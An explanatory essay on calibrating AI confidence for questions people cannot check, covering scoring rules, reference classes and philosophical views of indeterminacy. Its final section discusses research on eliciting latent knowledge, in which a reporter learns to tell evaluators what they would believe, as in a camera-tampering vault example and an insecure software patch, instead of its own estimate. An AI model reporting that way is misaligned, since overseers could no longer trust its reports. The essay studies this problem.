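# Whether AI uncertainty estimates can be trusted on questions humans cannot verify

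## Calibration and why it needs answers to check against

A language model (an AI system that learns to predict text) can attach a probability to almost any claim, including claims that nobody will be able to check for years. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a blog essay from July 2026, asked FutureSearch's forecasting system how likely it was that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040. The system answered 7%, drawing on 212 sources, in five minutes and at a cost of $8. A rival company's system, Preseen, gave 8.8%. A human superforecaster (someone with a record of unusually accurate forecasts) said 5 to 10%, depending on how one interprets an ambiguity in the question.

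Ideally, according to the essay, one would check the 7% forecast by waiting until 2040, but a single outcome would reveal little about whether 7% was right. If infections do halve, the forecast could still have been sound, since things with a 7% chance happen about one time in fourteen. If they don't, that result fits 7%, but it also fits 1% and 20%. The outcome may also be unclear, because the US does not routinely count colds, which was one of the system's reasons for its low number. The agreement among the three forecasters is some reassurance, though forecasters who read the same evidence in the same way can share a mistake.

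The usual approach is to judge many forecasts together instead of one alone. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, describes how the psychologist Philip Tetlock dealt with experts whose predictions were too vague for anyone to hold them to. Tetlock tied each forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline, and waited. Harford notes that waiting is "not wholly satisfactory" for his own subject, the probability that AI kills everyone. Where waiting does work, it produces resolved questions, whose outcomes are now known, and with enough of those one can start to score the forecaster.

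### Scoring a set of forecasts

Calibration is agreement between stated probabilities and how often the claims are true. *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (Dawid, 1982) gives the classic definition, in which a forecaster is well calibrated if, in the long run, 30 percent of the events given a 30 percent probability occur. We can therefore check the 7% about colds by collecting the system's other 7% claims and counting how many came true.

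Checking a forecaster's calibration requires many claims whose outcomes are known. Among 100 independent claims that each have a 7% chance, about 7 come true, give or take two or three. If 8 of a forecaster's 100 "7%" claims come true, the true rate could therefore plausibly be 5%, 7% or 10%. Telling 7% from 10% with any confidence takes several hundred resolved claims.

Most forecasters use many different numbers, and researchers want a single figure for the lot. The commonest is the expected calibration error (ECE). One sorts the answers into bins by confidence (0 to 10%, 10 to 20% and so on), takes the gap in each bin between average confidence and the share of correct answers, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by the number of answers in it:

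ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |accuracy in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. On 60 of them it states 90% confidence and gets 48 right, which is 80%. On the other 40 it states 60% confidence and gets 26 right, which is 65%. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08. ECE doesn't distinguish overconfidence from underconfidence, because it ignores the direction of each gap. To measure direction, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* (Michael, BenShushan and colleagues, 2026) also subtracts average accuracy from average confidence. In the example this gives 0.78 − 0.74 = 0.04, a mild overconfidence. Across the eleven models the paper tested, average confidence was 88% and average accuracy was 79%.

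The Brier score instead scores every forecast separately. It is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the thing happened, 0 if not), averaged over questions, and lower is better. Always saying 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, since the difference is always 0.5. A forecaster who always says 90% scores 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.09 if they are right 90% of the time, but 0.25 if they are right only 70% of the time, the same as always saying 50%.

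The Brier score comes from weather forecasting. In *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, Brier (1950) added the squared differences for both "rain" and "no rain", so his scores run from 0 to 2 and are twice the modern ones. In his worked example, it rained on 3 of 10 occasions. A forecaster who could not tell the occasions apart would do best by saying 30% every time, which scores 0.42 (0.21 on the modern scale). The actual forecasts did better, scoring 0.19 (about 0.095 on the modern scale).

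That 30% forecaster is perfectly calibrated but nearly useless to anyone deciding whether to carry an umbrella. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) make the general point in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that forecasts repeating the historical average are calibrated by construction but often lack sharpness, meaning that they spread probability widely across the possible outcomes. The 30% forecaster lacks discrimination, which is how well confidence separates true claims from false ones. A common measure, the AUROC, is the chance that a randomly chosen true claim got a higher probability than a randomly chosen false one, with ties counting half. It is 0.5 for pure guesswork and 1 for perfect separation.

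The table compares four invented forecasters over the same 100 days, 30 of them rainy. The ECE here is the gap between the stated chance of rain and how often it rained.

| Forecast | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% every day | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 30% every day | 0 | 0.21 | 0.50 |
| 90% on 20 days (18 rainy), 15% on 80 days (12 rainy) | 0 | 0.12 | 0.79 |
| 60% on every rainy day, 40% on every dry day | 0.40 | 0.16 | 1.00 |

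The forecaster in the last row always distinguishes wet days from dry ones, but the probabilities are badly off if taken at face value. A user with the record could correct them by reading 60% as "certain" and 40% as "no chance". Nobody can correct the 30% forecaster, because a constant forecast doesn't indicate which days will be wet. The Brier score measures calibration and discrimination together, which is why the third forecaster gets the best score.

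A Brier score means little without the questions that produced it. Someone who gives a 7% probability to each of a hundred claims, of which 7 come true, scores about 0.065. That is better than any score in the table because nearly all the claims were false. The forecaster did not distinguish true claims from false ones at all. Gneiting and Raftery therefore treat scores as directly comparable only when the forecasters faced the same set of situations.

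### Why honest reporting gets the best score

Brier worried that weather forecasters whose employers graded them could report whatever scored well instead of what they believed. He wanted a score that gave them no reason to do this. Such a score is now called a proper scoring rule, which means that forecasters get their best expected score by reporting their real beliefs. If every other report has a worse expected score, the rule is strictly proper.

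For the Brier score the proof takes one line. Let q be the forecaster's belief that the claim is true and p the number it reports. With probability q the claim turns out true and the penalty is (1 − p)²; with probability 1 − q it turns out false and the penalty is p². The expected penalty is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = p² − 2pq + q = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The forecaster controls only the (p − q)² term, which is zero when p = q and positive otherwise. The other term, q(1 − q), reflects how uncertain the forecaster is. A forecaster who believes the probability is 7% expects a penalty of 0.065 for saying 7%, 0.070 for saying zero and 0.082 for saying 20%.

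Some sensible-looking rules don't reward honest reports. Suppose the penalty were the distance between report and outcome, without the square. For a belief q and a report p, the expected penalty would be q + p(1 − 2q), which is smallest at p = 0 for any belief under 50%. Our forecaster would expect a penalty of 0.13 for honestly reporting 7% and 0.07 for reporting 0%. Training a model on this rule would teach it to round its probabilities to 0% or 100%.

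The guarantee covers honesty but not accuracy, so a forecaster with a badly wrong q still expects to do best by reporting it. Resolved questions expose the error. If r is the share of a forecaster's "7%" claims that come true, the same algebra gives an average penalty of (0.07 − r)² + r(1 − r), where the first term measures how far the stated 7% was from the actual frequency.

The derivation makes two assumptions. The first is that somebody observes the outcome, since the penalty cannot be computed without it. The second is that the report does not affect the outcome. The derivation holds q fixed while p varies, so if announcing p changes q, as publishing a forecast of a bank run might, the best report may differ from the one derived.

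Calibration requires observed outcomes in training as well as in grading. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) describes it, training a model to state calibrated confidence amounts to applying a proper scoring rule to the number in its text, so each training example needs a known answer. Methods that take less computation also need known answers. Temperature scaling leaves the model unchanged and adjusts its probabilities with a single factor, but fitting that factor requires answers already marked right or wrong. *Calibration without Ground Truth* (Kong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) notes that such methods rely heavily on human-labelled data, which is hard to get in highly specialised fields.

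### Reading confidence from a language model

A weather forecaster writes down one number. With a language model there are several places to look for its confidence:

- One can ask for a number, as Michael and colleagues did when they had models assign a probability to every option of a multiple-choice question.
- One can read the hedging words in an answer ("probably", "I'm not sure"), though someone must then decide what probability "probably" stands for.
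- One can take the token probability, which is the probability the model assigns to the words of its answer as it generates them, or to the word "True" when the prompt asks whether a proposed answer is true.
- One can put the same question many times and measure the agreement among samples, on the idea, as *Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (2025) puts it, that a confident model should give stable answers.
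- One can train a probe, a small classifier that reads a property such as "this statement is true" off the model's activations, the numbers inside the network as it processes text.

Stated confidence is a number or a hedge in the model's output. Researchers estimate internal confidence from token probabilities, repeated samples and probes. Some methods combine the two. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) includes a method in which the model gives its confidence as a digit from 0 to 9, and the researchers average all ten digits, weighted by their probabilities, instead of using only the digit it prints.

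These readings can differ for the same model and the same answer, and researchers haven't settled which to prefer. *Same Answer, Different Confidence* (2026) lists earlier comparisons that contradict each other. In one, stated numbers were better calibrated than probabilities estimated by sampling; in another, token probabilities did better on less common questions; in a third, agreement among samples did better than stated confidence. The paper also finds that which method appears best can depend on how one measures, even when the answers stay fixed. The wording of the prompt matters too, according to *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, and the later training that makes a model helpful and agreeable can damage the calibration of its token probabilities.

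Some ways of measuring a model's confidence give almost no information about whether its answers are correct. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that small models, with 3 to 9 billion parameters, state near-maximum confidence over 90% of the time when asked only for a percentage, whether or not the answer is correct. Their stated confidence therefore barely distinguishes right answers from wrong ones, and it also overstates how often they are right. A claim that a model is calibrated is incomplete unless it specifies how confidence was measured and on which questions.

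### A record belongs to a set of answers

Calibration is a property of a collection of answers, so a single answer can't be calibrated, just as a single coin toss can't be fair. For a claim about 2040, the harder part is specifying which questions belong in the collection.

Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts* (2022) illustrates it with the chance that Alice dies within twelve months. One could estimate this from the one-year death rate of a group she belongs to, but she belongs to many groups, and their death rates differ. The forecast about colds also belongs to several groups. It is one of the system's 7% claims, a medical claim, a claim about an ambitious philanthropic project, and a claim that resolves in fourteen years.

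A forecaster can be well calibrated over a whole collection of claims but poorly calibrated on subsets of it. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 7% probability to each of 200 claims, half medical and half political. If 2 medical claims and 12 political ones come true, the total is 14 out of 200, or exactly 7%, so the forecaster is perfectly calibrated overall. But the forecasts were too high for the medical claims, of which 2% came true, and too low for the political ones, of which 12% did. *On Individual Risk* (Dawid, 2014) distinguishes overall calibration, where the average forecast matches the overall frequency, from calibration at each stated probability and calibration within chosen subsets.

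Checking more subsets helps, and computer scientists have developed methods, called multicalibration, that aim for calibration in many overlapping groups at once. But *Does calibration mean what they say it means* (2024), which deals with risk scores for people, argues that those who read a calibrated score as an individual's probability give no reason for moving from the group to the person. Each subset also needs its own outcomes to check against, and claims that resolve in 2040 don't have any yet.

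A model's calibration record on questions with known answers may not hold for questions without them, since it sometimes carries over badly even between ordinary tests. The models that Michael and colleagues examined were overconfident on logic puzzles from a law-school entrance exam and tended to be underconfident on science trivia. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* reports an ECE of 17.62 points out of 100 on questions like those in the training data and 30.53 on unlike ones, when the researchers pooled stated confidence over repeated answers. Their training method cut these figures to 9.67 and 18.19, but the error was still nearly twice as large on the unfamiliar questions.

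Forecasting has the same gap. In a November essay, *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) judges that AI forecasters now equal or beat the best humans on traditional questions, such as who will win an election, and that the open problem is how their performance declines on other kinds of questions. One early data point comes from the Forecasting Research Institute, which had found about a year earlier that AI systems were significantly worse at conditional questions, such as how likely a stock market crash is if a particular party wins.

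People already judge informally whether a question is one that AI systems can forecast well. Astral Codex Ten also asked the two AI systems for the chance of a US–China treaty to slow down AI, with cryptographic checks on data centres, and got 1% and 2.2%. The author, whose movement is working for such a treaty, decided that the question was outside what these systems are probably good at. He may be right. But forecasting the common cold in 2040 is also very different from forecasting next month's election, so anyone who rejects the 1% treaty forecast on those grounds needs a reason to accept the 7% forecast about the cold.

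The Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project involving Tetlock that Harford describes, is a more systematic attempt. Its AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused disasters that kill anywhere from a thousand people to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of the largest at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. People can observe the smaller disasters, and Harford thinks we might well learn something about the larger ones from them. We can if whatever makes a forecaster good at judging the chance of losing a thousand lives also makes it good at judging the chance of losing 800 million. A good record on one set of questions is a reason to trust forecasts on another only under some assumption of this kind, which the record itself cannot establish.

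## Questions that cannot be checked and questions that have no answer

The reason a question can't be checked partly determines how far a forecaster's record carries over to it. Most uncheckable questions have a true answer that people can't find out, or can't find out in time. Others may have no true answer. A 7% probability for a question with no true answer can't mean what a 7% chance of rain means, and philosophers disagree about what it does mean.

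### Answers that exist but stay out of reach

Some questions have answers that can't be checked until much later. Suppose a system gives a 40% probability that the average sea level in 2100 will be at least half a metre above its level in 2000. Tide gauges and satellites already measure sea level, so people in 2100 should be able to check the claim. The 40% is an ordinary probability that people could bet on, but it can't be scored in time to help anyone decide today whether to trust the system.

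Other claims are too expensive to check. Suppose a medicine may double the risk of a rare complication, from 1 in 100,000 to 2 in 100,000. By the usual statistical standards, a randomised trial would need about 2.4 million people in each arm to have a good chance of detecting this. A 30% forecast that the medicine doubles the risk is still an ordinary probability. When the obstacle is expense, people can still check a sample, which they can't do when the answers all arrive too late. If a system makes a thousand claims that are expensive to verify, people can draw fifty at random and pay to check those. Because the draw was random, the results for the fifty are a fair estimate for the other 950, and nobody has to assume that the two groups of claims are alike.

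People may also lack the ability to judge. Suppose a system assigns a 90% probability that its long proof contains no mistake, and no mathematician can follow the proof. A perfect reasoner would assign 0% or 100%, because the proof is either sound or not, so the 90% reflects the system's limits. If the system is calibrated, nine in ten of the proofs it rates this way are sound. Asking people to mark the proofs anyway can make matters worse. If the judges reach the right verdict 70% of the time, whether or not the proof is sound, they will approve 0.9 × 0.7 + 0.1 × 0.3 = 66% of these proofs. A calibrated system would then look 24 points overconfident, and training on the judges' marks would teach it to report 66%.

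Some questions cannot be checked because the evidence is gone, such as whether it rained in London on 1 March 1200. If rain falls there on about one March day in three, 33% is a sensible answer, and it is an ordinary probability about an ordinary event. One could test the forecaster on medieval days for which a chronicle survives, though chroniclers may have recorded the weather mainly when it was bad. Field (2000), in *Indeterminacy, Degree of Belief, and Excluded Middle*, gives the more extreme example of certain details of the inside of a black hole, in a universe where some events happen by chance. An explorer would die before being able to observe them, and nobody outside could work them out from the black hole's past.

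A question may also concern what would have happened otherwise. Suppose that in a very large randomised trial, 80% of patients who took a drug recovered, compared with 60% of those who took a placebo. Anna took the drug and recovered. From the trial results, the probability that she would have recovered without it could be anywhere between 50% and 75%. If the drug never harms anyone, the 60 in 100 patients who would recover without it are all among the 80 who recover with it, which gives 60/80, or 75%. But if the drug helps 40 patients in 100 and harms 20, only 40 of the 80 would have recovered anyway, which gives 50%. Enrolling more patients would not narrow the range, because nobody can observe the same patient both with and without the drug. Conditional forecasts have the same problem when their condition isn't met. For example, once a party loses an election, nobody can score a forecast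 of what the stock market would do if that party won.

### Colds in 2040

The forecast that colds will halve by 2040 doesn't fit neatly into any one of these groups. Astral Codex Ten asked about colds, but FutureSearch's system answered about respiratory infections in the United States and warned that "measurement may be impossible". It cited the lack of routine surveillance and a 2020 to 2026 baseline distorted by people's behaviour during the pandemic.

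A government could pay to start swabbing randomly chosen households next year, which would supply the missing surveillance, but nobody can go back and swab people in 2019 to establish the baseline. The question is also vague about which baseline to use. If, to take invented numbers, Americans averaged 2.5 infections a year before the pandemic, 1.8 in the distorted years and 1.1 in 2040, the rate would have fallen by more than half from the older baseline but by less than half from the newer one. Unless the question specifies a baseline, even someone with a perfect medical record of every American couldn't say whether colds had halved.

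It is also unclear whether the 7% is the chance that infections halve or the chance that researchers can show they did. The number is low partly because a halving would be hard to demonstrate even if it happened. Suppose infections have a 10% chance of halving, and researchers could demonstrate a halving 70% of the time when it happens. Then 7% is the right forecast for a demonstrated halving but too low for an actual one. Whoever sets the question can remove the ambiguity by naming a survey and a baseline in advance. The forecast can then be checked, but it is about what the survey will report, which may not be quite what the philanthropists wanted to know.

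### When there may be nothing to find out

Before Newton, nobody distinguished an object's mass from its weight. A 3 kg stone on the Moon has three times the mass of a 1 kg stone on Earth, but only about half its weight. Is the stone on the Moon heavier, as people used the word before Newton? Field thinks nothing in their usage settles this, so there is no fact of the matter.

Field argues that science has relied on the distinction between questions that cannot be checked and questions that have no answer. Einstein and the physicist Hendrik Lorentz agreed that nobody could ever verify whether certain distant events were simultaneous in an absolute sense, but they disagreed about whether there was a fact to verify. Nearly everyone has taken that to be a real disagreement.

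Philosophers mostly discuss the difference between questions that cannot be checked and questions that have no answer through examples of vague words. Suppose Harry has 30,000 hairs, and everyone knows this but still hesitates over whether he is bald. Williamson (1997), in *Précis of "Vagueness"*, holds that "Harry is bald" is either true or false and that we cannot know which, a view called epistemicism. Dorr (2005), in *Williamson on Epistemicism*, sets out one of Williamson's arguments, in which the sentence "TW is thin" is either true or false, but we don't know that TW is thin and we don't know that he isn't, so there is something we don't know.

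For an epistemicist, ordinary probability applies to Harry. If the cutoff for baldness could equally well lie anywhere between 10,000 and 50,000 hairs, there is a 50% chance that Harry is bald. The view leaves logic and probability theory unchanged, which Williamson counts heavily in its favour. But it also implies that an exact number of hairs separates the bald from everyone else, and that nobody could ever discover this number. *On the Epistemic Status of Borderline Cases* (2012) observes that a correct verdict on a man right at the cutoff would be a matter of luck, and that nobody with normal human abilities could know it was correct. So even if the 50% is an ordinary probability, no record of resolved borderline cases could support it.

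Field finds epistemicism "beyond belief", because whether a borderline case is bald or rich seems nothing like a question about the inside of a black hole. He keeps classical logic, so he accepts that Harry is bald or not bald, but he denies that it must be a determinate fact which. He then changes the rules for degrees of belief. One starts by dividing 100% among three possibilities: Harry is determinately bald, he is determinately not bald, or there is no determinate fact. Suppose someone who has only heard about Harry's hair assigns 5%, 5% and 90%. Then, on Field's rule:

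- credence in "Harry is bald" = probability that he is determinately bald = 5%
- credence in "Harry is not bald" = probability that he is determinately not bald = 5%
- credence in "Harry is bald or not bald" = 100%

The shortfall in the first two lines, 100 − 10 = 90%, measures confidence that the question has no determinate answer. If this person meets Harry and finds him a clear borderline case, both credences drop to zero. For a man who certainly has either a full head of hair or none, there is no shortfall, and the two credences add up to 100%, as in ordinary probability. Unlike a single probability, Field's numbers can therefore distinguish someone who has no idea which answer is right (50% and 50%) from someone who is sure that there is no fact (0% and 0%).

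Applying Field's rule to everything philosophers have called indeterminate gives bad results. *Aristotelian indeterminacy and the open future* describes a standard reading of Aristotle, on which either there will be a sea battle tomorrow or there won't, but neither alternative is true yet. Anyone who thinks this about tomorrow's coin toss and follows the rule must give 0% to heads and 0% to tails. Forecasters who use the rule should treat the future as determinate but unknown.

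### Being in two minds

In *Vagueness-related Partial Belief and the Constitution of Borderline Cases*, Wright (2006) says that the central question about vagueness is what makes something a borderline case, and that philosophers have seldom tackled it explicitly. Stephen Schiffer's book *The Things We Mean* answers it by appealing to a special kind of partial belief. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, explains this partial belief as ambivalence rather than uncertainty. If Harry is a borderline case of baldness, we feel pulled both towards calling him bald and towards calling him not bald, without thinking that the truth determinately lies on one side.

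Schiffer's two kinds of partial belief combine differently. If two fair coins are about to land, one should give 25% to the claim that the first lands heads and the second tails. Now suppose the first coin is borderline shiny and the second borderline old, and one half-believes that the first is shiny and half-believes that the second is old. It doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that both claims are true. Schiffer's rule for clear borderline cases gives this result because it sets the degree of belief in "A and B" to the smaller of the two degrees, not their product.

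MacFarlane likes Schiffer's idea but finds problems with its rules. Suppose Tek is taller than Tim, both are borderline tall, and someone believes to degree 0.5 that Tek is tall and to degree 0.4 that Tim is. They then also believe to degree 0.5 that Tek is not tall. Schiffer's rule assigns 0.4 to both "Tim and Tek are both tall" and "Tim is tall and Tek is not", even though Tim is shorter. For people who are partly uncertain and partly ambivalent, Schiffer adds a law that the degrees of both kinds of belief in a claim and in its negation must sum to 1. MacFarlane constructs a case about a man's baldness and a woman's height in which Schiffer's own methods give a total of 0.97.

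Williams (2014), in *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, represents the attitude with a set of probabilities. He considers every acceptable way of making a vague word precise, which he calls a sharpening. On some sharpenings of "bald," Harry counts as bald and on others he doesn't, so the set contains both 100% and 0%. The table compares the four accounts when everyone agrees that Harry is a clear borderline case. For Schiffer, it shows only the vagueness-related kind of belief.

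| Account | Bald | Not bald | Bald and not bald | Bald or not bald |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Williamson | 50% | 50% | 0% | 100% |
| Field | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| Schiffer | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Williams | 0% or 100% | 100% or 0% | 0% | 100% |

Williams mainly asks how people should act on such attitudes. In his example, adapted from the philosopher Peter van Inwagen, Alpha is about to enter a machine, the Cabinet. A person named Omega will come out, and there will be no fact about whether Omega is Alpha. Alpha cares only about himself. He can spend his money on a party now, or invest it so that Omega becomes rich. Williams values investing at +100 if Alpha is Omega and −100 if he isn't, and the party at +10 and −90 in the same two cases.

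If the machine instead gave Alpha an ordinary 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected value of 0 and rejecting would have one of −40, so he should invest. When his survival is indeterminate, he has no probabilities for weighing the two outcomes. Williams considers a rule called Caprice, under which Alpha may choose any option that is best on at least one sharpening. He then adds a second rule, Randomize, under which Alpha chooses at random, in proportion to the sharpenings that favour each option.

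The two kinds of 30% therefore lead to different behaviour. With a 30% chance of survival, investing is worth −40 and rejecting −60, so Alpha should invest every time. If 30% of the sharpenings make him Omega, under Randomize he invests only 30% of the time. Someone who gets a 30% estimate from an AI system would need to know which kind it is before acting on it.

Williams presents this as a model of inconstant choice, not a proof that inconstancy is right, and he allows that different kinds of indeterminacy may call for different attitudes. Sarah Moss objects to his theory in *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy* and proposes alternatives in which rationality at a given moment places no essential requirements on how a person's choices fit together over time.

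### An untossed coin and the continuum hypothesis

The disagreement about baldness also affects counterfactuals. One example is whether a fair coin that nobody tossed would have landed heads if someone had tossed it, assuming the result would have been pure chance.

David Lewis held that a "would have" claim is true only if it holds in all of the most similar possible worlds where the toss happens. The coin lands heads in some of those worlds and tails in others, so "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false and should both get 0%. This resembles Field's pair of zeros, but here the zeros arise because each claim is false, and its negation should get 100%.

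Robert Stalnaker's theory instead selects a single most similar world, so one of the two claims must be true. When several worlds tie for most similar, it is indeterminate which claim is true. An epistemicist could accept this and give 50% to each claim. Field's rule gives 0% to each and 100% to "one or the other". Williams's model gives a set containing 0% and 100%. Schiffer also counts such conditionals as indeterminate. MacFarlane points out that, by Schiffer's rule, someone who half-believes each claim should also half-believe that the coin would have landed both heads and tails.

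Most people would probably say 50%. They may be answering a slightly different question, about what chance of heads the toss would have had. That chance is 50% on either theory.

The choice of theory also matters for Anna. The range of 50% to 75% assumed that there is a definite fact about how each patient would have done without the drug. If recovery depends partly on chance, "Anna would have recovered anyway" can be false under Lewis's theory even if she had a good chance of recovering without the drug. Her doctor could still use an estimate of that chance, but it wouldn't be the probability that the counterfactual is true.

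The continuum hypothesis is the claim that no set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. Kurt Gödel and Paul Cohen showed that mathematicians can neither refute nor prove it from the standard axioms of set theory, provided those axioms are consistent. As Field explains, one could hold that the hypothesis is objectively true or false but that we will probably never know which. A 30% credence in it would then be an ordinary credence, like one about the black hole. This view would extend epistemicism to mathematics, though Field says that, as far as he knows, Williamson has discussed the implications of his own argument only for vagueness.

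Field himself finds it far more plausible that our concept of a set isn't precise enough to settle the matter. He would let the credences in the hypothesis and its negation sum to less than 100%, and he thinks this affects how mathematicians work. Someone whose credences sum to 100% will worry about which is true and look for evidence, whereas someone who follows Field will think that talk of evidence is misguided and that both options are worth developing, perhaps for different applications. On Williams's approach, each acceptable interpretation of "set" would count as a sharpening. Schiffer's rule seems to fit this case least well, since it would have mathematicians half-believe the conjunction of the hypothesis and its negation, and they normally take a contradiction as proof that something has gone wrong.

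### Moral claims

Moral realists think there are moral facts that don't depend on anyone's opinion, so they can treat 60% confidence that eating meat is wrong as an ordinary probability. On their view, the claim is either true or false, and we can't check which because we lack the evidence or the ability.

An expressivist thinks that calling something wrong expresses an attitude, such as disapproval, instead of describing a fact. A person's 60% confidence that an act is wrong must then be some feature of that attitude. It can't be the strength of the disapproval, because people can be 60% sure that one act is monstrous and 99% sure that another is slightly wrong. Some expressivists therefore propose more complicated attitudes, in which confidence and importance can vary separately.

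Moral questions may also be indeterminate. According to MacFarlane, Schiffer holds that no moral proposition is determinately true, and that it is indeterminate even whether torturing children for fun is permissible. Someone could reject that view and still think that some moral questions lack answers. Williams, in *Indeterminate Oughts*, distinguishes people who can't find out what they ought to do from people for whom it is indeterminate what they ought to do. More evidence could help only the first group. A user could not tell from an AI system's bare 60% which group they were in. On Field's approach, someone unsure whether there are moral facts at all could give 45% to "wrong", 15% to "not wrong", and the remaining 40% to there being no fact.

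### Judging a pair of 5% answers

Suppose a system gives 5% to the claim that Harry is bald and 5% to its negation. Classical probability requires the two to sum to 100%, so a standard test would record a large error. On Field's view the answers may be exactly right, since they express 90% confidence that there is no determinate answer. A bettor could exploit these odds with a Dutch book, a set of bets that loses the system money whatever happens, but only if one of the two bets pays out. If there is no fact about whether Harry is bald, it is unclear who should collect. The bettors could appoint a referee, but they would then be betting on the referee's ruling, and ordinary probability applies to that.

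A system that gives low numbers to both a claim and its negation hasn't necessarily recognised indeterminacy. It may be inconsistent, or it may be reporting lower bounds, so that 5% means "at least 5%". Field thinks questions about combinations of claims can distinguish lower bounds from his kind of credence. On his rule, credence in "A or B" can't be less than credence in A plus credence in B minus credence in "A and B".

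Lower bounds can break this rule, as putting numbers into his example shows. Let A be the claim that a fair coin lands heads, and let C be an unrelated claim with a probability somewhere between 20% and 80%. Let B be the claim that A and C are both true or both false. The lower bounds for A and B are 50% each, and the lower bound for "A and B" is 10%, so under Field's rule the lower bound for "A or B" would have to be at least 90%, but it is 60%.

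An exact-looking 50% doesn't prove that the question has an answer, either. Williams imagines that it is indeterminate whether a word, "hails", means heads or tails. On either meaning, a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing hails, so his model gives 50%. Field's rule gives 0%, because no result would make it determinate that the coin had landed hails.

A more direct test would be to ask for the probabilities that the claim is true, that it is false, and that there is no fact of the matter. The 5% and 5% then become 5%, 5% and 90%, which sum to 100%. One could ask whether Harry, with his 30,000 hairs, is bald, and whether another man, whose hairs nobody has counted, has an odd number of them. A system that separates ignorance from indeterminacy should answer about 50%, 50% and 0% for the odd number, and give "no fact" a much higher probability for Harry.

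Even this test isn't neutral, because an epistemicist would give "no fact" 0% for Harry too. Field also allows that it can be vague where the borderline cases begin, and then his credences in all three options can sum to less than 100%. Marking answers about Harry therefore means taking a side in the dispute. The accounts agree much more about sea level in 2100 or rain in medieval London, at least once someone has defined what counts as half a metre or as rain. On those questions, a pair of 5% answers is a mistake.

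## Whether confidence tracks the model's belief or the evaluator's

Suppose a system gives 1,000 answers at 90% confidence, and people check 700 of them. They find 630 right, so the checked answers are perfectly calibrated. Without further assumptions, the accuracy of the other 300 could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, so the accuracy of all 1,000 could be anywhere from 63% to 93%.

Checking more answers narrows the range, because its width equals the unchecked share. Assumptions narrow it too. If the unchecked answers are no more accurate than the checked ones, the top of the range falls from 93% to 90%. If the questions are yes-or-no and the system does at least as well as chance on the unchecked ones, the bottom rises to 78%. A single figure of 90% requires assuming that the system is right equally often on checked and unchecked questions.

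If the 700 checked answers were a random sample of the 1,000, their accuracy would be a reasonable estimate of accuracy on the other 300. But people usually check the answers they can, and the remaining 300 are the ones that were too hard to check. If the system gets only 60% of those right, its overall accuracy is 81%, even though its accuracy on the 700 is still 90%.

Checks on other questions cannot always fill the gap either. Li and Yang (2026), in *Recalibrating Many Questions with Few Labels*, study a predictor that people apply to many kinds of yes-or-no question, with only a few known answers for each kind. If there is only one known answer per kind, one cannot tell whether every kind comes out "yes" half the time, or half the kinds always come out "yes" and the rest never do. Half the known answers are "yes" in both situations, however many kinds one looks at. Yet after seeing a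 single "yes", one should predict 50% for the next question of that kind in the first situation and 100% in the second. The safest compromise is 75%, which adds 1/16 to the Brier score in either situation. A few more known answers per kind soon make this loss small, but a kind of question that nobody can check has none.

### Two reporters with the same training record

The problem so far is only missing data. It gets worse if the system also learned to state its confidence from people's verdicts, because it may have learned to predict those verdicts. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) work through this problem using the example of an imaginary vault in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center.

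An AI system guards a diamond in a vault. Part of it, the predictor, forecasts what the vault's camera will show after a series of actions. Some actions tamper with the camera so that it still shows a diamond after a thief has taken the real one. The predictor has to account for the tampering to forecast that image correctly, so information about the tampering is somewhere in its computation. The owners therefore add a reporter, which reads the predictor's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on simple situations where they are sure of the answer.

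A direct translator, a reporter that finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms, would do perfectly in this training. So would a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would believe. The two give the same answers whenever that person would be right.

Applied to confidence, the argument needs these premises:

- The model has an estimate of its own, which sometimes differs from the evaluator's.
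- The training signal comes from evaluators' verdicts, on questions they can judge.
- On those questions a direct translator and a human simulator give the same answers, so they have the same training error.
- Nothing else about training reliably favours the direct translator.
- On harder questions the two report different probabilities.

If all of these conditions hold, a good record on questions that evaluators can judge doesn't show which kind of reporter one has. Christiano and colleagues mostly assume that evaluators make no mistakes in training. If evaluators do make mistakes, the human simulator copies them and gets the lower training error.

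### When the reviewer would say 90% and the model 30%

A reviewer reads a software patch, runs the tests, and estimates a 90% chance that it is secure. The model has detected that the patch interacts with the program's memory handling in a way the reviewer can't follow, so its own estimate is 30%. A direct translator, which reports the model's estimate, would give 30%, while a human simulator, which reports what the reviewer would conclude, would give 90%.

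If the model's estimate is accurate, 300 out of 1,000 such patches are secure, but the reviewers approve 900. The table gives each reporter's Brier score, where lower is better.

| Scored against | Human simulator (90%) | Direct translator (30%) |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the patch is secure | 0.57 | 0.21 |
| Whether the reviewer approves it | 0.09 | 0.45 |

Measured against the reviewers' verdicts, the human simulator is perfectly calibrated and the direct translator is underconfident by 60 points. Further training on those verdicts would push the direct translator's 30% up towards 90%. The Brier score doesn't help here, even though it is a proper scoring rule, because such rules reward an honest probability for whatever event they score, which in this case is the reviewer's approval.

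The direct translator's advantage depends on the model's estimate being good. If the 30% came from a misunderstanding about memory, the translator would still report 30%, and the reviewer's 90% might be closer to the truth.

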